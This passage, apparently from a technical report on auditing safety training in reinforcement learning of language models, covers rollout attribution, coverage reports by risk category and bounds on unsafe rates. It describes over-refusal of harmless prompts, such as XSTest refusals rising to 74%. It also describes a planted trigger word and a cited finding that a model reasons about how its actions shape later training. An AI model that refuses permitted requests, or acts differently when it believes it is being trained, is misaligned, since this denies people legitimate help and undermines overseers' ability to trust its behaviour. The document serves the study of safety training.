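For the two robots, RL-IF clearly improved on TracIn, and the sampling effect made almost no difference. But correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 are low. Squared, they mean that the scores account for only about 4% to 5% of the variation in the ranking of subsets. In FrozenLake, the sampling effect mattered, and TracIn did better than RL-IF without the sampling effect, although the uncertainties overlap. Liu and colleagues link this to FrozenLake's higher learning rate and flatter loss. They didn't measure these conditions in a language model, so it is unclear which column is the better guide to safety training.

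They also built a filter, RL-IF, on the version without the sampling effect and repeated the toxicity task with GPT-Neo, scoring answers over two rounds at a time. RL-IF reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as local filtering. But both filters removed at most 10% of the data in this test, whereas Hu and colleagues had removed about half, so the comparison doesn't show how RL-IF would do against local filtering at its best setting.

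### Comparing answers with a trusted set

A developer can compare each answer with examples of good behaviour instead of with the rest of the batch. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) do this in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* with Influence-Guided PPO, or I-PPO. They calculate the gradient that would make a language model more likely to produce a set of human-preferred solutions, then score each generated answer by the inner product of its gradient with that one. I-PPO discards answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

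They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. I-PPO's improvement was statistically significant in 36 of 45 comparisons. For example, the smallest model's most common answer was correct on 51.9% of GSM8K mathematics problems with I-PPO, compared with 48.6% with PPO. Discarding half of the answers at random worked less well. Some of the gain may come from the human solutions themselves, since ordinary PPO doesn't use them.

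The scores also reflected more than whether an answer was correct. Among answers with the right result, those with negative scores more often contained faulty logic, nonsense or missing steps. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with people on 93 of the 100 they checked. This suggests that the scores can reveal differences that the reward did not capture.

In a safety version, the trusted set could contain refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. An auditor would do better to score each rollout separately against each kind of example, because with a single average gradient, a rollout that makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests might score close to zero.

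### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Better training results show that filtering by influence scores is useful on average, but an auditor needs to know whether the scores can identify the specific rollouts behind a behaviour. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* by planting a behaviour with a known cause and checking whether attribution methods could find that cause.

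Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". Training began with ten supervised examples of this link, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO with four rollouts per group. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. The tracing task was to find the rollouts that received this bonus. After training, Nautiyal gave the model 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz". Three runs that differed only in random seed produced QZXBT in 100%, 40% and 70% of the answers.

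The claim that these rollouts caused the behaviour is supported by an earlier experiment with a closely matched setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without them lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random rollouts from the rest made no difference. This comparison may be less informative than it looks, because removing rollouts from silent groups wouldn't change the updates. The supervised examples also had a lasting effect. In one run, the model still produced QZXBT 65% of the time after retraining without the boosted rollouts.

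Each attribution method then ranked all the rollouts in the main experiment. If a run had 1,000 boosted rollouts, for example, the measure of success was the share of boosted ones in the method's top 1,000:

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the trigger's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TRAK-style method | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
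| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

All the methods scored more than four times chance. But ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method in two of the three runs.

### Why gradient size did so well

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives groups with varied rewards advantages of similar size. This experiment also had no KL penalty, so the size of a step's gradient mostly reflects how many of its groups had varied rewards. The bonus created that variation. If one of four rollouts gets a bonus of 8 and the others earn 0, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so the rollout with the bonus gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

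Format rewards or grader noise could create variation in the same way. An auditor who ranks safety prompts by their influence on refusals may therefore only be finding the prompts with mixed groups, which the auditor could find with far less computation from a log of rewards.

Nautiyal also calculated only one gradient for each training step in this part of the experiment, so all 16 rollouts in a step had the same score and no method could distinguish boosted rollouts from ordinary ones. Among early steps with a non-zero gradient, between 43% and 47% of the rollouts had received the bonus, and every method came within about three percentage points of that rate, as did random ranking. The methods had found the steps that trained the model, but not the rollouts from which it learned the trigger.

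An earlier version of the code saved only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient, which covered the representations of about 43 tokens and left out the trigger. Nautiyal replaced this with a sketch that combines all the parameters into 65,536 numbers.

### Results that changed with the run and the sample

To compare rollouts within a step, Nautiyal calculated a separate gradient for each one, using the model saved at step 100. The logs had stored only hashes of the original rollouts' text, so the model generated new rollouts. Nautiyal then measured how often a method ranked an answer containing QZXBT above an answer without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5. This tests whether a score can be used to identify rollouts that show the behaviour, which is easier than finding the rollouts that caused it.

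The model's fluency was a confound. At step 100, between 82% and 93% of the answers already contained the trigger, so an answer without it was unusual and the model gave it a lower probability. In the third run, ranking answers by the average log-probability of their tokens scored 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the best measure of gradient direction.

Nautiyal then adjusted for fluency and used a better target, the difference between the gradients of two sentences that were identical except for the trigger word. The table gives the scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

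| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 2 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 3 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

The first run alone suggests that direction doesn't work, while the second suggests that it does and that size doesn't. Even with the second run's model unchanged, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 when Nautiyal generated a new set of answers. The new score was below the original confidence interval, which understated the real uncertainty because it covered only the variation among answers in one set.

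### Looking only at the tokens that carry the behaviour

One result was consistent across all three runs. Nautiyal took the gradient for the trigger tokens alone, instead of for the whole answer, and compared it with two targets:

| Target | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QZXBT where it occurs in real answers | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| QZXBT placed at the start of a reply | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

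These are cosine similarities, which are 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The artificial target failed because it put the word in an unnatural position. An audit of refusals could fail for the same reason if it used a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that" as its target, but the model normally refuses in a different way or only after some reasoning.

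The positive result is weak because it shows that gradients for the same rare word point in similar directions in similar contexts, but doesn't identify the rollouts that taught the model to use the word. The model also uses the same parameters to read a token and to write it, which may add to the similarity. Still, focusing on a few tokens makes sense for refusals, because Young's theorem places the average safety signal in the tokens before the point where harm is decided, and a gradient for the whole answer mixes those tokens with many others.

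Nautiyal turns these problems into a checklist, which would apply to the theft request as follows:

| Check | In an audit of refusals |
|---|---|
| Compare with gradient size alone | See whether the targeted score finds anything that a ranking by size doesn't |
| Check the best achievable result | Make sure that the saved gradients can distinguish individual rollouts |
| Cover all the relevant parameters | Confirm that the sketch includes the parameters that affect refusals |
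| Build the target in its real context | Use refusals that the model actually wrote |
| Compare with fluency | See whether the score merely favours answers that the model finds likely |
| Repeat runs and samples | Train with several seeds and generate several sets of answers from each model |

In this small study, one researcher tested one model family with 1.5 billion parameters, one reinforcement learning method and one planted word. A simple text search would have found that word, whereas the cause of a subtle change in refusals might not resemble the behaviour at all. For individual rollouts, the researcher tested only gradient similarity, not TracIn or the TRAK-style method, and didn't test RL-IF at all. The study's version of local attribution scored zero on the full ranking because it considered only late rollouts, and the bonus had ended by step 200. The results show that these confounds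 can produce convincing but wrong attributions, but not that every method would fail on a larger model.

### Adding up rollouts, prompts and categories

An auditor usually wants to know about prompts or risk categories, not single rollouts. Within one training step, combining the rollouts' results for a prompt is simple. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects training problems for reinforcement learning, defines a problem's gradient as the average of its rollouts' gradients, each weighted by its advantage. With the advantages fixed, the prompt's inner product with a target is exactly the same weighted average of its rollouts' inner products with that target.

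The effects of removing each rollout don't add up, because GRPO calculates the advantages from the whole group. In a group with seven identical refusals and one response that gives tips, removing the tips makes all the remaining rewards equal, so the update disappears. Removing one refusal instead raises the multiplier s from the earlier formula from 0.331 to 0.350, which makes the update about 6% larger. The effects of the eight separate removals therefore add up to about 59% of the update instead of 100%. It is better to audit whole prompts, since removing a prompt removes its entire group and normally leaves the other groups' advantages unchanged at that step.

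Larger errors appear when an auditor adds up the estimates for similar prompts or for repeated uses of the same prompt. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that, for a prediction or its loss, the influence function's estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the effects of actual retraining need not add up this way.

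Suppose that training on n similar theft prompts gives a refusal rate of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the category has 50 of them:

| Calculation | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Remove one prompt from the 50, then multiply by 50 | 2.9 percentage points |
| Add one prompt to an untrained model, then multiply by 50 | 500 percentage points |
| Remove all 50 prompts | 99.5 percentage points |

The sum can be far too low or far too high, depending on where the auditor measures the effect of one prompt. Heo and colleagues reduce the error by adding a term for each pair of examples. Their estimate of the effect of removing a group S from N examples is

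(1/N) · ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) · uᵀH_f u

where u adds up H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ over the group and H_f contains the second derivatives of the target. The second term captures how much the examples overlap. This estimate matched retraining better than the plain sum in six tests, but these used small classifiers and fixed datasets. Reinforcement learning adds the problem that removing a category changes the rollouts for every other category. Hu and colleagues saw a sign of such interactions when removing every item with a negative score often worked less well than removing only some of them.

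Opposing effects, such as those of the theft and traveller's requests, can also cancel out in a category's total, so an auditor should add up harmful and harmless prompts separately.

### Testing a category by removing it

Because of these errors, auditors shouldn't name a rollout as the cause of a behaviour from its attribution score alone, but they can use the scores to choose what to test. Retraining without the category is still the real test, and how to do it depends on what the developer wants to explain.

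*MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes predicting how new models would behave on average from predicting how one specific model would have differed with different training data. An audit of a released model is about that specific model. With a fixed dataset, a developer can remove a prompt and keep the starting parameters and data order the same, so any difference in the result comes from the removal. In online reinforcement learning, the rollouts soon diverge even with the same random seed, because a changed model generates different text and gets different rewards.

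Comparing many runs is more practical. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the data changes the whole distribution of results across training runs. This can reveal effects that an average misses, such as a category whose removal makes a few runs much less safe. *f-INE* (2025) also includes training randomness in its definition of influence, after finding that scores varied widely between random seeds in settings other than reinforcement learning.

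The number of runs can be large. The three trigger rates in Nautiyal's main experiment, 100%, 40% and 70%, have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. At that level, a developer would need about 18 runs with a category and 18 without it for a 20-point difference to equal two standard errors. Testing ten categories against one shared set of normal runs would take 198 runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and many safety behaviours may vary less.

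The other prompts that the developer removes for comparison should have produced a similar number of mixed groups, because removing the same number of silent prompts would take away much less of the training signal.

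## How do per-prompt records become a report on risk categories?

A coverage report adds up the signal record by risk category and shows which categories produced a safety signal and which produced none. This helps an auditor decide where to look, since nobody can read a record with 10,000 entries and testing every category by retraining without it takes a lot of compute.

### The columns

| Column | Calculation | Use |
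|---|---|---|
| Prompts and groups | Each prompt counts once, each visit to it counts as one group | Exposure |
| Mixed share | Mixed groups ÷ all groups | How often the category could teach the model about safety |
| All-safe share | All-safe groups ÷ all groups | Finding prompts the model already handled when sampled |
| All-unsafe share | All-unsafe groups ÷ all groups | Finding prompts on which it kept failing |
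| Prompts never mixed | Prompts with no mixed group ÷ all prompts | Finding prompts that gave no safety signal at any visit |
| Share of signal | The category's total weight ÷ the total weight of all categories | Comparing categories |
| Effective number of prompts | (Σw)² ÷ Σw² | Seeing whether a few prompts supplied most of the signal |

All the columns use the safety verdict instead of the total reward, because differences in format or tone can make a group of eight refusals look active. Here a group's weight is the standard deviation of its safety verdicts, and w is a prompt's total weight over all its visits. A developer who has gradients could weight groups by gradient norm instead, as long as the coverage report names the measure.

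All-safe and all-unsafe groups need separate columns even though neither produces a reward-driven update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-failed group as the more important case, because the model hasn't yet produced a success to learn from.

Suppose a category has ten prompts, and the training system reused one so often that its weight is 91, while the other nine each have a weight of 1. The effective number of prompts is then 100² / (91² + 9 × 1²), or about 1.2. With equal weights it would be 10. In general it equals n / (1 + CV²), where n is the number of prompts and CV is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean.

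This number doesn't change if every weight halves, so it doesn't measure how strong the signal was. It also counts 50 rewordings of the theft request as 50 prompts. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found this kind of double counting when they audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items merged three older collections that were already in the audit. Counting it as new material would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. Developers should therefore group near-copies before they calculate the effective number.

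### A worked example

Take a training run with four categories, eight rollouts per group and four visits to each prompt:

| Category | Prompts | Groups | Mixed | All-safe | All-unsafe | Prompts never mixed | Share of signal | Effective prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit wrongdoing | 1,500 | 6,000 | 3,600 (60%) | 35% | 5% | 20% | 69.6% | 1,080 |
| Hate | 750 | 3,000 | 1,500 (50%) | 30% | 20% | 40% | 29.0% | 417 |
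| Privacy | 225 | 900 | 90 (10%) | 88% | 2% | 87% | 1.4% | 27 |
| Self-harm | 25 | 100 | 0 (0%) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
| All | 2,500 | 10,000 | 5,190 (51.9%) | 37.9% | 10.2% | 33% | 100% | 1,521 |

All 800 self-harm rollouts were unsafe, so the safety reward never taught the model to respond differently to those prompts. A reader who saw only the bottom row might still conclude that training had worked on all four categories, since about half of all groups were mixed. The overall all-unsafe share wouldn't point to self-harm either, because 600 of the 1,018 all-unsafe groups are about hate. The unweighted average of the four mixed shares is lower, at 30%, but it also doesn't identify the category that failed.

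Privacy has 9% of the groups but 1.4% of the signal. Most of its mixed groups contain a single lapse, so their average weight is 0.35, compared with 0.42 for illicit wrongdoing and hate. Privacy's 90 mixed groups came from 30 prompts, of which 15 were mixed at all four visits and 15 at two. If these groups have the same weight, the effective number of prompts is 90² / (15 × 4² + 15 × 2²) = 27.

The column for prompts that never produced a mixed group also helps separate chance from real differences between prompts. If every privacy prompt had a 10% chance of a mixed group at each visit, 66% of them (0.9⁴) would never produce one in four visits. The actual figure is 87%, so the prompts probably differ a good deal, and more visits to most of them would add little.

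*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports on a model trained with GRPO to decide which clinical findings to ask for. Over three runs, the model's average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, while its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The test set had only two high-risk cases, so this fall is weak evidence that training made the model worse at high-risk cases in general.

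### How much a uniform result can rule out

An all-safe group doesn't show that the model always answers the prompt safely. If the true unsafe rate is u and the rollouts are independent, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Safe answers, with no unsafe ones | Equivalent in groups of eight | Upper limit on the unsafe rate |
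|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 31% |
| 24 | 3 | 12% |
| 800 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 375 | 0.1% |

For all-unsafe groups, the same limits apply to the refusal rate. After eight unsafe answers, the model might still refuse the prompt up to 31% of the time. After 800 unsafe answers, the average refusal rate for the self-harm prompts could be up to 0.4%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the allowed error equally between the upper and lower limits. At 95% confidence, each limit gets 2.5%, which raises the upper limit for eight safe answers from 31% to 37%. A coverage report should therefore state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided. The limit also depends on the sampling temperature. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at temperature 0.7 but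 four at 1.0.

This method can't reliably detect very rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that an aligned model may answer a prompt unsafely only once in a million attempts, which ten samples would almost never reveal. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. If the harm classifier is right, the true unsafe rate is at least this sum. A developer could use this search to show that a prompt with no recorded failures can still produce unsafe answers, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the unsafe rate.

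### When pooling breaks the calculation

The meaning of the 0.1% limit for 3,000 safe answers depends on which prompts the answers came from. Suppose they came from 375 prompts with eight rollouts each. If prompt i has unsafe rate pᵢ, the chance that all the answers are safe is the product of (1 − pᵢ)⁸ over the prompts. For a given average rate p̄, this product is largest when all the prompts have the same rate, so it is at most (1 − p̄)³⁰⁰⁰. The 0.1% limit therefore holds for the average unsafe rate over these 375 prompts.

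A low average unsafe rate doesn't mean that every prompt has a low rate. One prompt could have an unsafe rate of 31% while the other 374 had a rate of zero, and the average would still be only 0.08%. An auditor who selects the prompts with perfect records makes this problem worse, because out of 1,000 prompts with an unsafe rate of 31%, about 50 will produce eight safe answers out of eight by chance.

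The 0.1% limit also does not hold for new requests in the same category. Suppose the model always answers 0.8% of such requests unsafely and the rest safely. A random sample of 375 prompts would miss all the ones it answers unsafely 5% of the time, however many rollouts the developer generated for each prompt. In this worst case, the limit depends on the number of prompts and rises to 0.8%. If the 375 prompts are rewordings of only 20 requests, the limit could be as high as 14%. These figures also assume that the requests are a random sample of what users ask, but developers usually write or generate them.

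Repeated visits cause a different problem, because the model changes between them. If the model gave eight safe answers to a prompt at each of steps 40, 400 and 900, the limit of 12% applies to the average over three versions of the model. Only the last eight answers came from the version at step 900, so its limit is still 31%, and later training may have changed the model again.

Rollouts from the same visit may not be independent either. If a fault in the sampling software produced eight copies of one answer, the group would contain only one observation, and the upper limit would be 95%. If the grader misses half of the unsafe answers, the limit for eight apparently safe answers doubles from 31% to 62%.

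### Choosing the categories

Someone has to decide what counts as a category before anyone can add up the signal. The obvious choice is the developer's own safety policy, since the policy often determines the reward. But outsiders can compare two developers only if both use the same list, and published lists differ widely:

- *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, self-harm and specialised advice.
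- Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged the labels of nine datasets into 15 categories.
- *CHILLGuard* (2026) has 31 detailed categories based on Chinese law, because its developers found that existing lists fit neither Chinese regulation nor the homophones and euphemisms that Chinese users write.
- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that screens users' requests, has 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, including harmless ones.

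The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counts more than 1,700 risks collected from published frameworks, so a single list is unlikely to replace all the others.

A finer list makes it easier to find a gap but leaves less evidence in each row. The table shows what would happen if 10,000 groups of eight were spread evenly over some of these lists and every answer were safe:

| List | Categories | Groups in each | Upper limit on the average unsafe rate |
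|---|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | 12 | 833 | 0.04% |
| Mo and colleagues | 15 | 667 | 0.06% |
| *CHILLGuard* | 31 | 323 | 0.1% |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, categories | 490 | 20 | 1.8% |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, subcategories | 2,940 | 3 | 10% |

The HaloGuard developers argue that such fine labels lead to more varied prompts, because a language model asked to write prompts about "violence" tends to produce a few typical ones. They say fine labels also make failures easier to locate and to match with another organisation's policy, but they warn of sparse cells, inconsistent boundaries and labelling errors. In operation, their classifier uses a much shorter list of labels than the one used to create its training data. A coverage report can likewise show a dozen rows and let a reader expand any that look suspicious.

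Onuoha and colleagues translate one list into another using rules that would also suit a coverage report. They found at least ten labelling schemes that didn't match each other. They map a label only if its definition fits, since similar names can mean different things, and record it under two categories if it covers both. They leave labels that fit nowhere outside the list, and always keep the original label in the record. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, puts such labels under "Others". That avoids a forced match, but if the row grows large, a kind of harm can go unnoticed in it.

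### Wrong labels and several labels

Labelling errors distort the results for small categories most. Suppose the developer in the worked example had mislabelled 1% of the illicit wrongdoing groups as self-harm. The self-harm row would gain 60 groups, about 36 of them mixed. Its mixed share would rise from zero to 22.5%, so the category would no longer look untrained.

Errors of this size are plausible. Mo and colleagues had three language models label 32,460 conversations as safe or unsafe and assign the unsafe ones to categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 conversations (38%), and people had to settle these cases. An automatic classifier may also be much better at detecting harm than at categorising it. On two datasets it hadn't seen in training, the largest version of the researchers' own system told safe from unsafe correctly 87% of the time, but its F1 score for categorisation, which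 penalises both missed and wrongly assigned categories, was only 53%.

Human labels aren't always better. In one dataset from Kenya, trained local annotators sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Their agreement was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Onuoha and colleagues read this as evidence that the categories didn't match distinctions the annotators made themselves. If so, more careful labelling wouldn't fix the problem, and the developer should merge or redefine the categories.

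Many prompts belong in more than one category. A request for an ex-partner's address in order to threaten them concerns both privacy and harassment. Mo and colleagues found that 35% of their unsafe examples belonged to multiple categories. For the mixed and silent shares, the developer can count such a prompt in full under each label, although the rows then add up to more than the number of groups. For the share of signal, the developer can divide the prompt's weight equally between its labels.

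Neither rule shows whether prompts about privacy alone produced any signal. If all the mixed privacy groups also carry the harassment label, the model may have learned from the reward to refuse threats but not to protect addresses. The coverage report should therefore also give the mixed share for prompts with a single label.

### Silent slices of a live category

A category can have many mixed groups and still contain a language, an attack style or a setting with none. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 hate groups in the worked example are in English, 300 are in Hausa, and all 1,500 mixed groups are in English. The hate row still shows a mixed share of 50%, although the model learned nothing directly from the Hausa prompts.

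Onuoha and colleagues reviewed a small test, with 14 prompts per language, in which a model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 40% in Hausa. They also found no dataset with self-harm labels for Hausa, whether original, translated or synthetic. A report broken down by language should leave the cell for self-harm in Hausa blank instead of showing 0%, because 0% would suggest that training included such prompts and they produced no signal.

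Tasks in which the model uses tools need their own breakdown, since their harms often don't fit risk categories made for chat. Onuoha and colleagues describe a well-designed Kiswahili test of fraud and data leaks by AI agents that matched none of their six categories. A reader might conclude that somebody had tested Kiswahili safety, although the test didn't cover hate or self-harm. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained models on 2,353 tool-use cases built from a list of risk categories and risk patterns. They warn that the models may still fail on attacks outside that list. One of their test prompts is "clear unnecessary files", which is harmful only if the agent deletes something the user needs.

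Attack styles are harder to define. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded a model's internal activations for each. Prompts from different attack families often produced similar activations, so several rows in a coverage report might describe attacks that the model processes in much the same way. When they chose 100 training prompts to cover the activations as widely as possible, the trained model refused 498 of 2,000 test attacks, a modest gain over the 461 refused with a random choice. They didn't test choosing prompts evenly from the attack families, so the result doesn't show that the written labels are useless.

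Breaking the data down by every attribute at once soon leaves too few groups in each cell. Twelve categories, ten languages, five attack styles and two settings make 1,200 combinations, or about eight groups each out of 10,000. Separate tables for category by language, category by attack style and category by setting need only 204 cells. These tables can miss a gap that exists only in, say, Hausa role-play attacks about self-harm, so an auditor would have to look for such gaps separately. HaloGuard similarly crosses each subcategory of its training data with the form of the request, the level of detail and the format of the content, and adds prompts to cells that have too few.

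### Prompts lost before training

A coverage report that starts with the training set leaves out every prompt that the developer lost while building it. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured this loss for supervised training on political persuasion. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful prompt, used a classifier to check that it had, and kept only the prompts with an accepted refusal. They define the drop set as

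D = H \ f⁻¹(Ref)

which is the set of all harmful prompts H without those for which the pipeline f produced an accepted refusal. With one attempt per prompt, the drop set contained 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%. A later build retried failed prompts with stronger instructions and lost only 79, or 0.20%.

The drop set contains the prompts that the model wouldn't refuse even when told to, which may be the hardest ones. In reinforcement learning, many of them would probably have appeared in the all-unsafe column. Here they are missing from the data, so the remaining prompts look fully covered. The researchers didn't save a list of the prompts dropped from their first build, so nobody can tell which subjects it lost.

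It is less clear how much dropping prompts affects the finished model. All of the researchers' strategies for building the data made the model refuse far more political requests, and they don't claim that the versions with fewer dropped prompts worked best. In one repair, they paired each dropped prompt with a general refusal written for a different prompt. A count of prompts would include these as covered, so the coverage report should count them separately.

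Other companies' filters can also block prompts. Loye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate safe examples for one of their comparison models, partly because GPT-5.1's filters blocked more of these requests. A coverage report should therefore begin with the number of prompts collected in each category, then give the number lost at each step and why. In the worked example, the 25 self-harm prompts could be what remained of 125 collected.

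### Harmless look-alikes

The columns so far can make a model that refuses everything look excellent. To catch this, a coverage report needs a second table for harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as the traveller's question about thieves on trains. A group passes when the model helps, so the silent groups divide into those where it always helped and those where it always refused. With one harmless group for every five harmful ones, the table for the same run might look like this:

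| Category | Harmless groups | Mixed | Always helped | Always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit wrongdoing | 1,200 | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Hate | 600 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Privacy | 180 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Self-harm | 20 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model refuses most harmless questions about privacy, so the first table's result that 88% of the harmful privacy groups were all-safe is not clear evidence of success. In 70% of the harmless privacy groups, no rollout was helpful, so GRPO had no helpful answer to reinforce. Training therefore does as little to correct this excessive refusal as it does to correct the unsafe self-harm answers.

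López-Ávila and colleagues measured how large the side effect can be. Training only on refusals of political requests, in the build with retries, cut unsafe answers on three general tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 2% to 74%. In another experiment, they added harmless political prompts similar to the harmful ones. Refusals of these harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

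Harmless prompts can also be lost before training. The same researchers generated 12,175 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words and kept 11,955. A classifier rejected 157 as harmful. The losses were about 6% for prompts about statistics and for journalism or satire, but 1.3% for words with two meanings. The other 63 prompts were dropped because the model didn't give an acceptable helpful answer. The model probably refused some of these unnecessarily, which would make them the most useful prompts to train on.

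The HaloGuard developers avoid uneven coverage by requiring a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, and their software stops with an error if one is missing. A coverage report could apply the same check by listing each harmful category that has no harmless look-alikes.

### The comparison with code coverage

Software developers have long used a similar report called code coverage, which gives the share of a program's lines, or of the branches at its decision points, that run during testing. It is most useful for finding gaps, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is weaker evidence that the code works, since a test can run a line without checking the result. A mixed group is a little like a decision point where the tests have taken both branches. It gives the training method something to compare, but doesn't guarantee that the model learned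 the intended lesson.

The comparison with code coverage fails in several ways. Running a test normally leaves the program unchanged, so the same test covers the same lines each time. Training changes the model, and whether a prompt produces a mixed group depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can give different results. A drop in code coverage is usually a warning, but the mixed share of a risk category should fall as the model learns to answer its prompts safely. A line that never ran is definitely untested, but a model may learn to handle a silent category from training on other categories.

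The biggest difference is what 100% means. A program has a finite list of lines, and its developers can't improve their coverage by leaving some out unless they change the program or the coverage tool's settings. Nobody can list every harmful request, so the model's developer chooses which prompts to count. In the worked example, deleting all 25 self-harm prompts would raise the overall mixed share from 51.9% to 52.4%.

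## What does silence in a risk category say about the model?

A coverage report can show that 88% of the privacy groups were all-safe, but not why. The model may have learned to protect private information before reinforcement learning began, in which case the developer can leave the category alone. Or the grader may have missed addresses that the model gave away, in which case the category needs urgent work. The signal record looks the same either way, so the auditor has to test the model and the grader to find out which happened.

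### Causes of uniform verdicts and tests for them

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already learned the behaviour | Give the copy from before reinforcement learning new requests from the category, with paraphrases and translations | It answers nearly all of them safely |
| Safe answers are too rare to sample | Generate 1,000 or more rollouts per prompt | A few refusals appear |
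| The grader can't see the difference | Regrade the stored rollouts with a second grader, and have people read a sample | The new verdicts vary within groups |
| The sampling settings are too narrow | Sample again at a higher temperature, without any cut-off on unlikely tokens | Groups become mixed |

A model that recognises when it is being trained may also answer differently than it does in ordinary use. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training.

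An auditor can test new privacy requests on copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier copy already handles them, the all-safe groups reflect earlier learning. If the earlier copy fails and the finished model passes, the model learned the behaviour during reinforcement learning, probably from other categories, since this one supplied little or no safety signal. Paraphrases and translations show how far the learning extends. The CHASE defender and the model in the Hausa test would both have looked much safer if tested only on plain English prompts.

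Sampling many more rollouts matters most for categories where every sampled response was unsafe. If the model refuses a self-harm prompt 0.1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has less than a 1% chance of containing a refusal, while 1,000 rollouts have a 63% chance. Sampling 1,000 rollouts on each of 25 such prompts should produce about 25 refusals. When refusals are this rare, the developer would do better to supply examples of them.

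The all-unsafe groups that Chen and colleagues counted could have occurred because the model rarely refused or because the grader missed its refusals. Their human raters and the automatic judge found similar error rates in the trained models, which makes a faulty grader the less likely explanation.

**Sampling settings.** At temperature T, a token that had probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the model starts its answer to a self-harm request with "Here" 99% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time:

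| Setting | Chance of "Sorry" | Groups of eight with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 1% | 7.7% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 2.8% | 21% |
| Temperature 1.0, keeping only the likeliest tokens, up to 95% in total | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off in the last row is a common option in text generation software. It removes "Sorry" completely, so even a million rollouts wouldn't produce it. An auditor who only ran more rollouts would wrongly conclude that the model had no refusals to reinforce. At a high temperature, someone should read the answers that made a group mixed, since some may just be garbled.

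Two graders can miss the same thing, especially if their training data was similar. People should therefore read some of the answers the graders agree on, as well as those they disagree on.

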